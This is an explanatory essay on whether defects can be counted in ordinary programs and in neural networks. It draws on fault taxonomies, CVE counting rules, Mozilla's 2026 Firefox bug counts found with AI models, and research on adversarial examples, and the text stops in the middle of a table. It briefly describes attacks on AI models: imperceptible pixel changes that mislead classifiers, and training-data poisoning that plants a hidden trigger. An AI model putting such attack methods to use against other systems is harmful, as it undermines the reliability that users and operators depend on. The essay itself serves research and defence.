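# Counting defects in neural networks compared with discrete programs

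## How defects are counted in ordinary programs

A software defect, also called a bug or a fault, is a property of a program that makes it give wrong results on some inputs. Engineers treat defects as countable. A bug tracker numbers each one, release notes list those that a new version fixes, and a project manager may want to know how many are left. Neural networks, the technology behind image recognition, machine translation and chatbots, also give wrong results on some inputs, and people speak of bugs in them too. But nobody wrote a network's behaviour line by line, and it is an open question whether a network has a set of defects that can be counted this way. Counting works for ordinary programs, though it depends on more conventions than a tracker's numbered list shows.

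### Faults, errors and failures

Research on dependable computing has fixed definitions of failure, error and fault, set out in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is a wrong part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. An input activates a dormant fault, which produces an error. The error spreads through the state, and if it reaches the output, the system fails.

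A program of four statements, which Jaoua, Frias and Mili (2014) use in *On Faults and Faulty Programs*, is small enough to follow by hand. It should read a whole number x and write the remainder that x² leaves on division by 5. The programmer has doubled x instead of squaring it:

```
read(x);
x = x * 2;
x = x % 5;
write(x);
```

| x | Value after the doubling | Value after a correct squaring | Output | Correct output | Result |
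|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | No error |
| 5 | 10 | 25 | 0 | 0 | Error, no failure |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 4 | Error and failure |

When x = 2, the faulty line runs but gives the right value, because doubling and squaring 2 both give 4. When x = 5, the program holds 10 instead of 25, but both numbers leave the remainder 0, so the output is still correct. Of the three inputs, only x = 3 produces a wrong output. Many errors in real systems also never affect the output, because a later step overwrites the wrong value, nothing uses it, or, as Avizienis and colleagues add, redundancy in the system compensates for it.

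This program's output is right only when x² and 2x leave the same remainder when divided by 5. This means x(x − 2) must be a multiple of 5, which happens when x itself leaves the remainder 0 or 2. All other inputs fail, starting with 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9 and 11. A single wrong character in the source therefore causes infinitely many inputs to fail, which is a good reason to count defects separately from the inputs that expose them.

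All of this requires a *specification*, a statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. In this example, the specification is "x² mod 5". The same four lines would have no defect if the specification were "2x mod 5". Avizienis and colleagues also recognize failures in which the program meets its specification but the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. Testing also needs an *oracle*, a procedure that decides whether a given output is correct. The remainder function's outputs can be checked by hand, but for a browser or a compiler, deciding whether an output is correct can be the hard part of testing.

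How often a program fails depends on which part of the *input space* (the set of all inputs the program could receive) people use. The probability distribution of inputs in use is the program's *operational profile*. If every remainder is equally likely, the program above fails three times in five. If its users only type numbers that end in 0 or 5, it never fails, even though it still contains the fault.

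The fault's location is also uncertain, because the program can be repaired in more than one place. The obvious repair is to replace the doubling with a squaring. Jaoua and colleagues point out that a programmer could instead keep the doubling and change the next statement to halve the result, square it and take the remainder, or insert a new statement between the two. The specification determines whether a given run is a failure, but not which line or how many lines are to blame, so several researchers have tried to define a single fault formally.

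### What a trained network is

Suppose someone wanted the same remainder function from a neural network. A network is a long formula made of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products and passes on the sum, usually after a small adjustment such as replacing negative sums with zero. A toy network has a few hundred weights and a large language model has billions or more. The developer sets them with an optimisation procedure rather than by hand, starting from random weights and a collection of examples, here pairs such as (3, 4) and (7, 4). The procedure computes the network's answers, measures how far off they are, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. It repeats these steps many thousands of times and produces a final list of numbers.

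The squaring rule appears nowhere in that list. Engineers wrote code for the multiplications and the training, and that code can have ordinary bugs. But if the finished network answers 1 when the input is 3, the code may be flawless, with no line that doubles the input instead of squaring it. A large share of the weights contributed to the wrong answer, and the same weights contribute to right answers. The notions of specification, oracle, input space and failure apply to the network fairly easily, at least where somebody can say what the right answer is. The notion of a fault has no obvious counterpart. A "hypothesized cause" could be a mislabelled training example or a gap in the training data, but the definition gives no way to tell where one such cause stops and the next begins.

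### The Firefox counts of 2026

That boundary is sometimes unclear in ordinary programs too, and organisations settle it by rule. Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, published an unusually well documented case in 2026. In February it began using language models from the AI company Anthropic to look for security bugs in Firefox, and a first round with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. In April, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that Firefox 150 contained fixes for 271 vulnerabilities (defects that an attacker might be able to use) that an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, had helped identify. The announcement ended by claiming that the defects in such software are finite.

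Readers who looked for the 271 found different counts. The usual public record of a vulnerability is a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier. The official advisory, Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 150* (2026), lists 43. Forty are separate entries, most of which name an outside researcher as the reporter. The other three are groups titled "Memory safety bugs", which are bugs that make a program read or write memory it shouldn't, such as memory it has already freed. A later Mozilla article, *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, gave the group sizes as 154, 55 and 107, a total of 316, and counted 423 security bugs fixed in April overall.

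| Figure | What one unit is | What the count takes in |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | A CVE identifier | The advisory for Firefox 150 |
| 316 | A bug | The contents of the three grouped identifiers |
| 271 | A bug | Finds made with Claude Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 |
| 423 | A bug | All security fixes in Firefox releases in April, whoever found the bug |

The figures are consistent. The three groups total 316 rather than 271 because they include bugs that Mozilla's own people found by any method. Its security team also inspects code by hand, runs other models, and uses *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program masses of generated inputs and watching for crashes. The April total is the 271, plus 41 bugs that outsiders reported and 111 others that Mozilla found internally. Mozilla splits those 111 roughly into thirds: bugs found with Mythos Preview but fixed in releases other than Firefox 150,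 bugs found with other models, and bugs found with techniques such as fuzzing. A third of 111 is 37, so the bugs that Mozilla found with Mythos Preview and fixed in April number about 308. Nobody announced that figure, but it would have been just as correct as 271.

Mozilla also counts bugs by severity. It rated 180 of the 271 bugs high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A bug is rated high if normal behaviour such as visiting a web page can trigger it, moderate if the victim would have to take unusual and complex steps, and low if it is a nuisance, such as a crash that does no harm. (The top rating, critical, differs from high only in that the bug is public knowledge or already in use by attackers.) None of these three ratings means that anybody has built a working attack. Mozilla generally does not try to build one. It rates a bug high based on typical crash symptoms and assumes that an attacker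 with enough effort could exploit it, which saves time and avoids dismissing a dangerous bug by mistake. These counts therefore do not give the number of ways to break into Firefox 149, and that number would not be a simple fraction of 271 either, because a real attack usually has to chain several bugs together.

A count of fixed bugs depends at least as much on how hard people looked, and with what tools, as on the state of the program. Mozilla shipped about 20 to 30 security fixes a month through 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Two of the bugs it made public had been in the code for 15 and 20 years, so the increase came mostly from a change in the search rather than a decline in the browser's quality. Mozilla says it has not yet found all the bugs.

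Mozilla then changed its counting rule. According to a note in its *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (13 October 2026), it no longer groups the memory bugs it finds internally and now issues a separate advisory for each. Firefox 159 followed two weeks later and fixed 167 vulnerabilities, 108 of them rated high. Clubic's French news report *Firefox 159 est là et corrige 167 failles de sécurité* gives these figures and cites the new rule as one reason for the large number. Tamindir's Turkish report *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* (2026) credits 102 of the entries to Mozilla's staff, 41 to OpenAI and 24 to independent researchers, and warns against comparing the total with earlier releases.

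Firefox 159 has almost four times as many vulnerability identifiers as Firefox 150, 167 against 43. But under the new rule, Firefox 150 would have had its forty separate entries and up to 316 more, about 350 in all. On that count, Firefox 159 has fewer than half as many. Even this comparison is not quite fair, because Mozilla moved to a faster release cycle in September and each release now collects fewer weeks of fixes. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, write that "CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security", because software vendors need not assign identifiers to vulnerabilities they discover themselves. A competitor with the same bugs could fix them without publishing any identifiers.

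### From a suspicion to a numbered bug

All these totals count entries in Mozilla's bug tracker, and they aren't arbitrary because an entry is a fairly well-defined unit. Several steps make it so, beginning with a *reproducible test case*. This is an input, or a short program that produces one, that makes the browser fail again whenever someone runs it. In earlier experiments without this step, Mozilla's engineers asked older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, to read high-risk code and report what looked vulnerable, but too many reports were false alarms for the approach to be practical. The 2026 system lets the model write and run test cases, so a suspected bug that can't be reproduced is discarded before it reaches an engineer. Mozilla describes the core of the model's instructions as little more than a statement that this part of the code contains a bug and a request to find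 it and build a test case.

Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026) reports that every confirmed issue from the first collaboration with Anthropic came with a reproducible test case. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) now also requires one from outsiders who want a reward, and suggests demonstrating the bug in a version of Firefox built with AddressSanitizer. This tool detects forbidden memory accesses while a program runs, and it serves as the oracle for a large part of the count. It needs no specification of how a web page ought to look, since a browser should never use memory after releasing it, whatever the page. This may be partly why memory bugs make up so much of the total (97 of the 167 entries for Firefox 159 concern use of memory after release, by Clubic's figures). Where no such tool exists, a wrong output can go unnoticed.

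Some failures are hard to reproduce. Avizienis and colleagues call a fault *elusive* if nobody can activate it systematically, and they judge that most faults left in large software are elusive because activation depends on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests. Mozilla's examples fit this description. One is a *race condition*, a bug that appears only if two operations happen to overlap in time, and its test case floods the browser with thousands of certificate hashes to prolong the overlap. Another needs an HTML table with more than 65,535 rows, enough to overflow a 16-bit number in the layout code, and years of fuzzing had missed it. When testing for escapes from the *sandbox*, the restricted process in which Firefox runs web page content, Mozilla assumes that an attacker has already taken over that process through another bug, so it lets the model alter the browser's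 own code there.

The next step is *deduplication*, which means comparing a new finding with the bugs already on file. Mozilla runs many searches in parallel, each on a particular file, while outside researchers search the same code, so the same bug can turn up more than once. In March Mozilla reported a rise in duplicates and reserved a seven-day window in which its own automated tools may find a bug first. This rule affects how many bugs count as external finds, of which there were 41 in April, but not how many bugs exist.

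After that, someone writes a patch, someone else reviews it, and testers run the test case again. More than 100 people contributed code to the 2026 effort. An older bug, which Mozilla recorded as *Spot fix for pwn2own-2022 sandbox escape*, illustrates why the retest matters (Pwn2Own is a hacking contest). Firefox's privileged main process, called the parent process, took text from the sandboxed process and used it as the name under which to file a notification. In JavaScript, the name `__proto__` refers to an object's *prototype*, a shared object from which other objects inherit properties. An attacker who sent that name could plant a value that appeared throughout the parent process's own JavaScript, a technique known as prototype pollution, and could build on that to escape the sandbox.

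Mozilla patched the line. The test for the patch sent such a message and checked whether the planted value had appeared. The patch passed in a fresh installation but failed when a tester restarted the browser and ran the check again, because Firefox loads saved notifications from disk at startup through separate code that the patch had not changed. Mozilla reopened the bug, added a second patch and verified the result on several operating systems. Both patches were recorded under one bug number, although counting one defect per corrected place would have given two.

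### Frozen prototypes

The engineers knew that they had not fixed the underlying problem. In the discussion of the notification bug, they explain that they chose the narrow repair because time was short and a general one would affect a lot of code. The general repair followed in June 2022, in Mozilla's *Try to automatically seal Object/Array/Function constructors/prototypes in the shared system global*. It freezes the most basic JavaScript prototypes in the environment that the browser's internal modules share. Frozen objects cannot be changed, so an attacker who gets the parent process to write to one of these prototypes achieves nothing. An early version broke a test library that redefines a built-in function, and the engineers had to withdraw it and restrict the freeze to the shared environment.

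Four years later, while reading the logs of the 2026 search, Mozilla's engineers saw many attempts by the models to escape the sandbox through prototype pollution, and the frozen prototypes had stopped them. Mozilla calls this more rewarding than finding and fixing more bugs. But it is hard to say how many defects the change removed, which is a problem for anyone counting them.

Going by the tracker, freezing the prototypes fixed no defects. Mozilla filed the notification bug as a "defect" but the freeze as a "task", with a keyword that it uses for desirable security improvements. One could also argue that the freeze fixed one defect, a design that let any internal module alter objects that every other module relied on. Or one could count each place where the parent process uses untrusted text as a property name without checking it. Mozilla had received several reports of escapes by this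 route before it changed the design, but the number of unreported places is unknown, and the freeze removed most of the reason to look for them. Counting the blocked attempts in the logs wouldn't give that number, since several may have aimed at the same line of code, and an attempt doesn't prove that there was a flaw to exploit.

In the terms of Avizienis and colleagues, the third way of counting most accurately describes what happened in the code. Oddly, though, a company that used it to judge engineers by the number of defects they fixed would count the two notification patches as one fix and the freeze as none. The freeze did not correct any careless lines that remain. It only keeps their effects out of the shared prototypes, which stops the faults from causing failures but does not remove them.

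## Choosing what counts as one defect in a neural network

The number of defects Mozilla removed by freezing Firefox's prototypes depends on what counts as one defect, and software researchers have never agreed on a definition. Bergstra (2012), in *Four Conceptions of Instruction Sequence Faults*, observes that papers on software testing use the word "fault" constantly and almost never explain it. A 2003 IEEE standard defines a fault as an incorrect step, process or data definition in a program. Ayad, AlBlwi and Mili, in *Detecting Faults vs. Revealing Failures*, object that this definition requires a separate specification of the correct step at every point in the program, which hardly any program has. In practice, an engineer calls a line faulty after guessing what its author meant it to do.

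### Relative correctness

One line of research avoids the guesswork by starting from the inputs that a program handles correctly. Diallo, Ghardallou and Mili (2016), in *Program Repair by Stepwise Correctness Enhancement*, call this set the program's *competence domain*. If P(s) is the output of program P on input s, and R is the set of acceptable input-output pairs, then

CD(P) = {s : (s, P(s)) is in R}.

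A program P′ is *more correct* than P if CD(P′) contains all of CD(P), and *strictly* more correct if CD(P′) also contains at least one other input. P′ may give different outputs from P, as long as they satisfy the specification. A program is correct in the ordinary, absolute sense if its competence domain contains every input covered by the specification.

Being more correct is a stricter condition than being right more often. The program that doubles x instead of squaring it is right when x leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 on division by 5. A program that ignores x and always writes 1 is right when the remainder is 1 or 4. Each is right on two inputs in five, but neither is more correct, because each is wrong on the inputs the other gets right. Even a program that was right on four inputs in five would not be more correct than the doubling program if it was wrong when the remainder was 2.

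A fault is then a part of the program that someone could replace to make the whole program strictly more correct. The definition needs a choice of *granularity*, meaning the size of part that counts: a statement, an expression, a single operator, or a set of these. Diallo and colleagues illustrate it with a short program that should add up the elements a[1] to a[N] of an array whose first element is a[0]:

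```
x = 0; i = 0;
while (i < N) {
    x = x + a[i];
    i = i + 1;
}
```

The loop adds a[0] to a[N−1], so the sum includes one element too many at the start and lacks one at the end. It comes out right only when a[0] and a[N] happen to be equal. A programmer can repair the loop by making it run from 1 to N, which means changing both `i = 0` and `i < N`. Or the programmer can leave the loop alone and add a[i+1] instead of a[i]. Two arrays with N = 3 are enough to compare these repairs with half-finished ones:

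| Version | Sum for 5, 1, 2, 5 (correct: 8) | Sum for 4, 1, 2, 5 (correct: 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 7 |
| Only the start changed to `i = 1` | 3 | 3 |
| Only the limit changed to `i < N+1` | 13 | 12 |
| Start and limit both changed | 8 | 8 |
| Only a[i] changed to a[i+1] | 8 | 8 |

Changing only the start breaks the first array, which the original program summed correctly, so `i = 0` is not a fault by itself. Neither is `i < N`, for the same reason. The two together are a fault, and so is `x = x + a[i]`. The program therefore has a *fault density* (the number of faults) of 2 and a *fault depth* (the smallest number of repairs that would make it correct) of 1.

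The faults have no unique location or number. The programmer can blame either the loop bounds or the addition, and once one is repaired, the other is no longer a fault. If two programmers each make a different one of these repairs and merge their work, the loop sums the elements from a[2] to one beyond the end of the array, and the program again has a density of 2 and a depth of 1. The density also depends on granularity. If only single statements and expressions counted as parts, and not sets of them, the loop bounds would no longer count as a part and the density would be 1.

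In a second experiment, Diallo and colleagues took a correct program that writes a number as a difference of two squares and flipped a plus or minus sign in three places. A tool then generated 48 variants of the broken program, each with one arithmetic operator replaced. On the test data, none of the variants was correct, but two were strictly more correct than the broken program. No further replacement improved the first of these. The second had reversed one of the three sign changes, and three of its own 48 variants improved on it. Two of those three could not be improved by another replacement, but a single replacement in the third restored the original program. The researchers concluded only that the broken program had at least two faults and was at most three repairs from correctness, although they had made exactly three changes.

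Testing researchers often plant a number of changes in a program and say that it has that many faults. *Quantifying Faultiness* (2021) reports making eight such changes to tcas, a standard benchmark program, and concludes that it is wrong to say the result has eight faults. Repairing one of N faults does not necessarily leave N − 1 either, as the array program shows. Ayad and colleagues cite an argument that depth is the better measure for this reason. Depth at least measures how much repair work remains, but an engineer can use it only if somebody can find the shortest sequence of repairs that makes the program correct. Jaoua and colleagues conclude that the ambiguity in counting faults also makes any forecast of the remaining faults uncertain.

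### What can be fixed independently

People who assign CVE identifiers need a rule they can apply quickly. HSSEDI's *Suggestions for Simplifying the Common Vulnerability and Exposures (CVE) Counting Method* (2016), prepared for the US Department of Homeland Security, mentions a rule of thumb of five minutes' research for each missing piece of information. At that time, CVE counted vulnerabilities by the type of mistake, so if a researcher published five vulnerabilities of the same type in the same version of a product within a day, all five shared one identifier. HSSEDI proposed asking instead whether each vulnerability could be fixed independently of the others.

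The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) now use that test. Vulnerabilities that can be fixed independently should get different identifiers, and conditions that depend on each other should count as one vulnerability. In the rules' example, a *buffer overflow* (writing past the end of a block of memory) happens only after an *integer overflow* (a number growing too large for its storage), so the two count as one vulnerability, even though an engineer could point to two mistakes. By the same reasoning, the faulty array program would get one identifier, because either repair makes the other unnecessary. Here the independent-fix rule agrees with depth but not with density.

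The CVE Program's rules expressly leave the meaning of "Independently Fixable" to the assigning organisation's judgment, and most of the rules are recommendations, which allows practices such as Mozilla's grouped identifiers. If an assigner can't tell whether two issues are independently fixable, the program recommends a single identifier. If it can't tell whether two products share the same vulnerable code, the program recommends separate ones, so uncertainty lowers the count in the first case and raises it in the second. An incomplete fix may lead to a new identifier or keep the old one.

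The rules' only provision for AI models is that the type of technology must not be the sole reason for assigning or refusing an identifier. That has not settled what to do with a network that gives wrong answers. In January 2025, the CVE Program (2025) reported that its AI working group had surveyed members on which cases deserved an identifier and got "surprisingly mixed results". By October, the group had drafted a guide, and it told the CVE Board (2025) that most issues arise in the applications built around AI models, not in the models.

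The chip maker NVIDIA argues in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* that CVE identifiers exist to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses", and that a network misled by a manipulated input is computing what its weights prescribe. Since anyone with unrestricted access can mislead any model this way, an identifier for one model would give its users nothing to act on. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, a model whose training data an attacker has poisoned so that a hidden trigger makes it misbehave. In that case, the altered weights are a distinct object that users can identify and replace.

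NVIDIA distributes both models and the software that runs them, so it has a commercial interest in what receives an identifier. Its argument is convincing for weaknesses that all networks share, but less so for a specific, repeatable failure that one model has and its competitors do not, because a user could switch models in response. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) propose a separate disclosure process for such cases. A report about a machine-learning model would have to meet statistical thresholds, and an adjudication process would decide whether the issue is valid. The unit would then be a pattern over many outputs rather than a line of code that somebody can correct.

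### Faulty weights

The researchers wrote these definitions for program text, so applying them to a network's weights is an extrapolation from their work. A simple test case is a made-up network with a single unit. The unit has two inputs, a and b, and three trained numbers: a weight for each input and a threshold. It outputs "yes" if the weighted sum of the inputs exceeds the threshold.

Suppose first that each input is either 0 or 1 and that the unit should output "yes" only when both are 1. Training produces the weights 1.5 and 1.4 and the threshold 3. When both inputs are 1, the sum is 2.9, so the unit wrongly outputs "no". Its outputs for the other three combinations are correct. Raising the first weight to 1.7, raising the second to 1.7, or lowering the threshold to 2.8 would each correct the error and keep the other outputs correct. Every trained number in the network is therefore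 a fault. This one wrong output corresponds to a density of 3 and a depth of 1.

Larger networks tested on a finite set of examples are likely to behave the same way. If a network gets an example wrong by a small enough margin, a tiny change to almost any weight that influences the answer will correct it, and the change may be too small to affect the examples the network already gets right. A network with a billion weights could then have hundreds of millions of faults because it misread one photograph.

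The result reverses when the inputs can vary continuously. Let a and b now be any numbers from 0 to 1, and let the correct answer be "yes" whenever a + b is greater than 1.5. Weights of 2 and 2 with a threshold of 3 would do this perfectly, but training has produced 1.8 and 2.2. The network is right almost everywhere and wrong on two thin wedges of inputs. In one it answers "no" where it should answer "yes", and in the other it does the opposite. Raising the first weight shrinks one wedge and widens the other:

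| Input (a, b) | Correct answer | Sum and answer with first weight 1.8 | Sum and answer with first weight 1.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.54) | Yes | 2.988, no | 3.018, yes |
| (0.44, 1) | No | 2.992, no | 3.005, yes |

Lowering the weight does the reverse, and the same trade-off applies to the second weight and to the threshold. Changing any single number makes the network fail on some input that it now gets right, so at the granularity of single numbers this network has no faults, although it fails on infinitely many inputs. At the granularity of pairs, it has three faults. An engineer can make the network correct by setting both weights to 2, by setting the first weight to 2.2 and the threshold to 3.3, or by setting the second weight to 1.8 and the threshold to 2.7.

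If the whole list of weights counts as a single part, and some list would make the network correct, then switching to that list is a single repair. Every faulty network would then have a density of 1 and a depth of 1, which would make the count useless. Bergstra argues that a fault in a program should be a small fraction of it, possibly scattered over several places, and assumes a limit of 5% for the sake of argument. Applied to a network, this limit rules out replacing every weight, but a single fault could still include any 50 million weights out of a billion. Networks are also usually improved by further training, which normally changes most of the weights at once and so exceeds the limit.

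An engineer would also have to show that a change breaks nothing that worked before. For programs, Diallo and colleagues recommend testing a repair on inputs that the old version got right, and they sort the results by whether both versions succeed, only the new one does, only the old one does, or neither does. A repair passes if there are no inputs on which only the old version succeeds. Further training tends to make a network fail on some inputs it used to get right, even when overall accuracy rises, so the improved network is usually not more correct in this strict sense.

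Even an empty group would prove little, because the test covers only a sample of the competence domain. There are about 10^7,398 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 levels for each of the three colours. Most are visual noise with no correct answer, but there are still far too many meaningful images to test, and the only oracle for them is a person looking at each one.

The independent-fix rule also fails to give a definite count. An engineer can usually train a network to memorise the correct answer for one misread photograph, but the same weights produce all the other answers, so the fix is likely to disturb some of them. Two such fixes may also interfere with each other. The count could range from one defect per failing input, if fixes still count as independent despite these disturbances, to one for the whole network, if they don't.

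### Units other than weights

If weights make poor units, we need another unit for counting defects. Suppose a network in a car reads road signs and mistakes some snow-covered stop signs for give-way signs. An engineer could count the photographs it misreads, the connected regions of misread images, or the groups of misread photographs that look alike. The engineer could also look for causes: a mechanism inside the network, a lack of snowy pictures in the training data, or a bug in the training code.

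Training code is ordinary software, and its bugs can be traced to particular lines. In *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2020), Nargiz Humbatova and colleagues classified the mistakes developers make in this code. They examined 1,059 items from the programming sites GitHub and Stack Overflow about the software libraries TensorFlow, Keras and PyTorch, and interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners. Their taxonomy has five main categories: the model's structure, the format of its inputs and internal data, the training process, the use of graphics processors, and calls to the library. They then surveyed 21 other developers about 15 kinds of fault, 13 of which at least half the developers had encountered.

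The training heading also includes poor training data, such as wrong labels or too few examples, so the taxonomy covers more than mistakes in code. It makes sense to count these faults because an engineer can find and correct each one. But correcting the code doesn't change the existing network. Somebody has to retrain it, and the new network will have different weights and possibly different failures.

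| Unit | What it counts in the road-sign example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Failing input | Each misread photograph | Shared causes; the total grows with the number of photographs tried |
| Failure region | Each connected set of misread images | A single cause behind several separate regions |
| Failure cluster | "Snow-covered stop signs", if a stated procedure groups them | Different causes behind failures that look alike |
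| Internal mechanism | A group of units that reacts to white patches as if they were part of a give-way sign | Failures with no separable mechanism, and the right answers to which the same units contribute |
| Gap in the training data | The lack of snowy pictures | Failures on kinds of picture that the data covers well |
| Bug in the training code | A line that swaps the red and blue values of every picture | Failures of a network that flawless code produced |

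A count in one of these units can't be converted into a count in another. The single-unit network with continuous inputs has infinitely many failing inputs, two failure regions and no faulty weight, and one change to a pair of numbers repairs it. In the road-sign network, one swapped line could cause thousands of misread photographs in a dozen clusters, and it might take both the swapped line and the lack of snowy pictures to produce a single cluster. Gaps in the data are particularly hard to count. Snow, wet snow and snow at dusk could be one gap or three, and a missing kind of picture may do no harm because the network reads such pictures correctly without it.

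Which unit to count depends on the purpose of the count. A customer comparing two networks cares how often each one fails, whatever the cause. An engineer planning a month's work needs to count causes that somebody can remove. Of the six units, only training-code bugs have clear boundaries.

### Whether a wrong prediction is a defect

All of this assumes that misreading a sign is a defect, or at least evidence of one. Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind take that view in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (2019), where they define a bug as any behaviour that is inconsistent with a system's specification. In their example, a network correctly classifies a photograph of a sloth with more than 99% confidence. After a change of at most 0.0078 to each pixel value, which a person can't see, the network classifies the picture just as confidently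 as a race car.

A precise specification against this doesn't need to mention sloths. It can require the network to give two images the same label if they differ by no more than 0.0078 in any pixel. Software can check this rule without a human oracle. For some networks, a technique called *formal verification* can prove that the rule holds for every image near a given one. The method that Kohli and colleagues describe calculates outer limits on what the network could output for those images. If every output within those limits is acceptable, there is no violation. Otherwise, there may be a violation, or the limits may be too loose.

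This definition describes what Avizienis and colleagues call failures, not faults. A successful proof shows that there are no violations of one rule on one set of inputs, but a failed proof doesn't show how many there are. Kohli and colleagues also tested software agents that navigate mazes and match human performance on average. They deliberately searched for mazes that would defeat the agents and found surprisingly simple ones in which the agents failed completely. The agents kept failing even after the researchers removed many of the walls. The definition would count each maze as a separate bug, although the repeated failures suggest that many of these bugs share a cause.

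Christian Kästner, a software engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued the opposite in his 2020 essay *Machine Learning is Requirements Engineering*. He doesn't count a single wrong prediction as a bug, because everyone involved expects the trained model to be wrong some of the time. He asks instead whether the model as a whole fits its purpose well enough. Developers use machine learning mostly where nobody can write down the specification. For example, there is no complete rule for which arrangements of pixels show a stop sign, and if there were, a programmer could implement it without machine learning.

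The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of requirement. The sloth rule covers every image, so one violation breaks it. A requirement to read at least 99% of stop signs correctly allows any individual misreading and is broken only when the model misreads more than 1% of them. The model either meets such a target or misses it, so it can have at most one defect per target. Kästner's view better describes how people evaluate most networks today, but a car whose model meets the target can still endanger a passenger by misreading a single stop sign.

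A driver-assistance system can cause an accident even when every component works as designed. ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers such hazards. In the standard, a *functional insufficiency* is the underlying shortcoming, either in the specification or in the system's performance, and a *triggering condition* is the set of circumstances that brings out the hazard. In the road-sign example, the network's poor recognition of partly covered signs is the insufficiency and snow on a sign is the triggering condition. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this approach to AI components in road vehicles.

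The vocabulary resembles the older pair of fault and activating input, but using it does not require identifying a faulty part. An engineer can list triggering conditions, test each one and restrict the system's use where it performs badly. The length of the list depends on how finely the engineer divides the conditions. For example, low sun, a wet road, and the two together can be two entries or three. Under the standard, some hazardous conditions are expected to remain unknown, so even a careful list is not a full count.

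### Adversarial examples as bugs or features

Inputs that somebody has changed slightly to mislead a network, like the altered sloth photograph, are called *adversarial examples*. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, a 2019 paper by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, argues that they aren't bugs, even though they look like obvious ones. According to the paper, images contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the correct label, and a network trained for accuracy learns to use them. An attacker can then add the faint pattern of another class, and the network responds to it as it has learned to.

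Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training picture slightly to make an existing network assign it to a different class, then relabelled it with that class. A picture of a dog might still look like a dog to a person but carry the label "cat". They then trained a new network on only these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels. If the alterations had been meaningless quirks of the first network, the new one should have learned nothing useful about real cats. When the researchers chose the target classes at random, the new network classified about 63% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. When they instead used the next class on the list as the target, so that the visible content of the pictures misled the new network, it reached about 44%.

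Preetum Nakkiran replied in the journal *Distill* the same year with *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He designed an attack that misled one particular network but not others trained separately on the same data, then repeated the relabelling experiment with the pictures it produced. This time the new network mostly learned to match what the pictures visibly showed to the shifted labels, and it did not learn to classify ordinary photographs correctly. The alterations had misled the network they were made for even though they contained no generally useful pattern.

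Nakkiran also built a task, telling nearly black images from nearly white ones, in which the only useful pattern was obvious. A network trained on a limited sample with some wrong labels was still easy to mislead, so adversarial examples can also come from *overfitting*, in which a network learns patterns that appear in its training sample only by chance. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such adversarial examples exist. Their experiment shows that many alterations carry useful patterns, but it doesn't show that all of them do.

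Under relative correctness, the count depends on whether an adversarial example exploits a useful pattern or a quirk of overfitting. If a network relies on a faint but useful pattern, removing that reliance will probably make it wrong on some ordinary photographs that it now gets right, and networks trained to resist adversarial examples do tend to be less accurate on ordinary pictures. Such a change doesn't make the network more correct, so by the definition of Diallo and colleagues the reliance is not a fault, however easily an attacker can exploit it. A quirk that comes from overfitting might be removable without losing any correct answers, and it would then be a fault. Two adversarial examples can therefore look the same to a person even though only one of them comes from a fault.

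That reasoning covers only ordinary photographs. If the specification also requires the right answer on altered ones, the same change corrects the network's answers on some inputs and makes them wrong on others, so relative correctness doesn't rank the two networks. Whether there is a defect then depends on which inputs matter more, and the definition doesn't weight them.

Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis offered a third explanation in 2025, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. *Superposition* is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In a space of 100 dimensions, at most 100 directions can be at right angles to each other. If the network stores 1,000 features there, some directions must overlap, and a change to one feature slightly changes the reading of others. An attacker can make many tiny changes whose side effects all increase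 the same unrelated feature.

Gorton and Lewis varied the amount of superposition in small artificial networks and found that it controlled how easily the networks could be misled. Training such networks to resist adversarial examples reduced their superposition, and the same training did so in ResNet18, a widely used image classifier. However, the researchers did not change ResNet18's superposition directly to test whether its resistance would change too. Superposition may therefore be one of several causes of vulnerability to adversarial examples in realistic networks.

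If overlap between features explains adversarial examples, they have something like a common cause, but it is still hard to say how many defects there are. Each overlapping pair of features could count as one, and 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs. Or the lack of room for the features could count as a single defect. Correcting one pair would not remove it, because moving two features' directions apart in a crowded space pushes them closer to others.

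## Whether the set of defects is finite

Whether someone can count every defect in a neural network depends on three separate things: whether there are finitely many failing inputs, whether there are finitely many failure regions, and whether there are few enough defects for people to find them all.

### Failing inputs

The single-unit network with weights of 1.8 and 2.2 fails on infinitely many points in its two thin wedges. But a computer stores each input with limited precision, so only a finite number of inputs can ever reach the network. If a and b take evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, an engineer can try every pair and count the failures:

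| Precision of each input | Possible inputs | Failing inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 256 | 4 |
| 8 bits | 65,536 | 833 |
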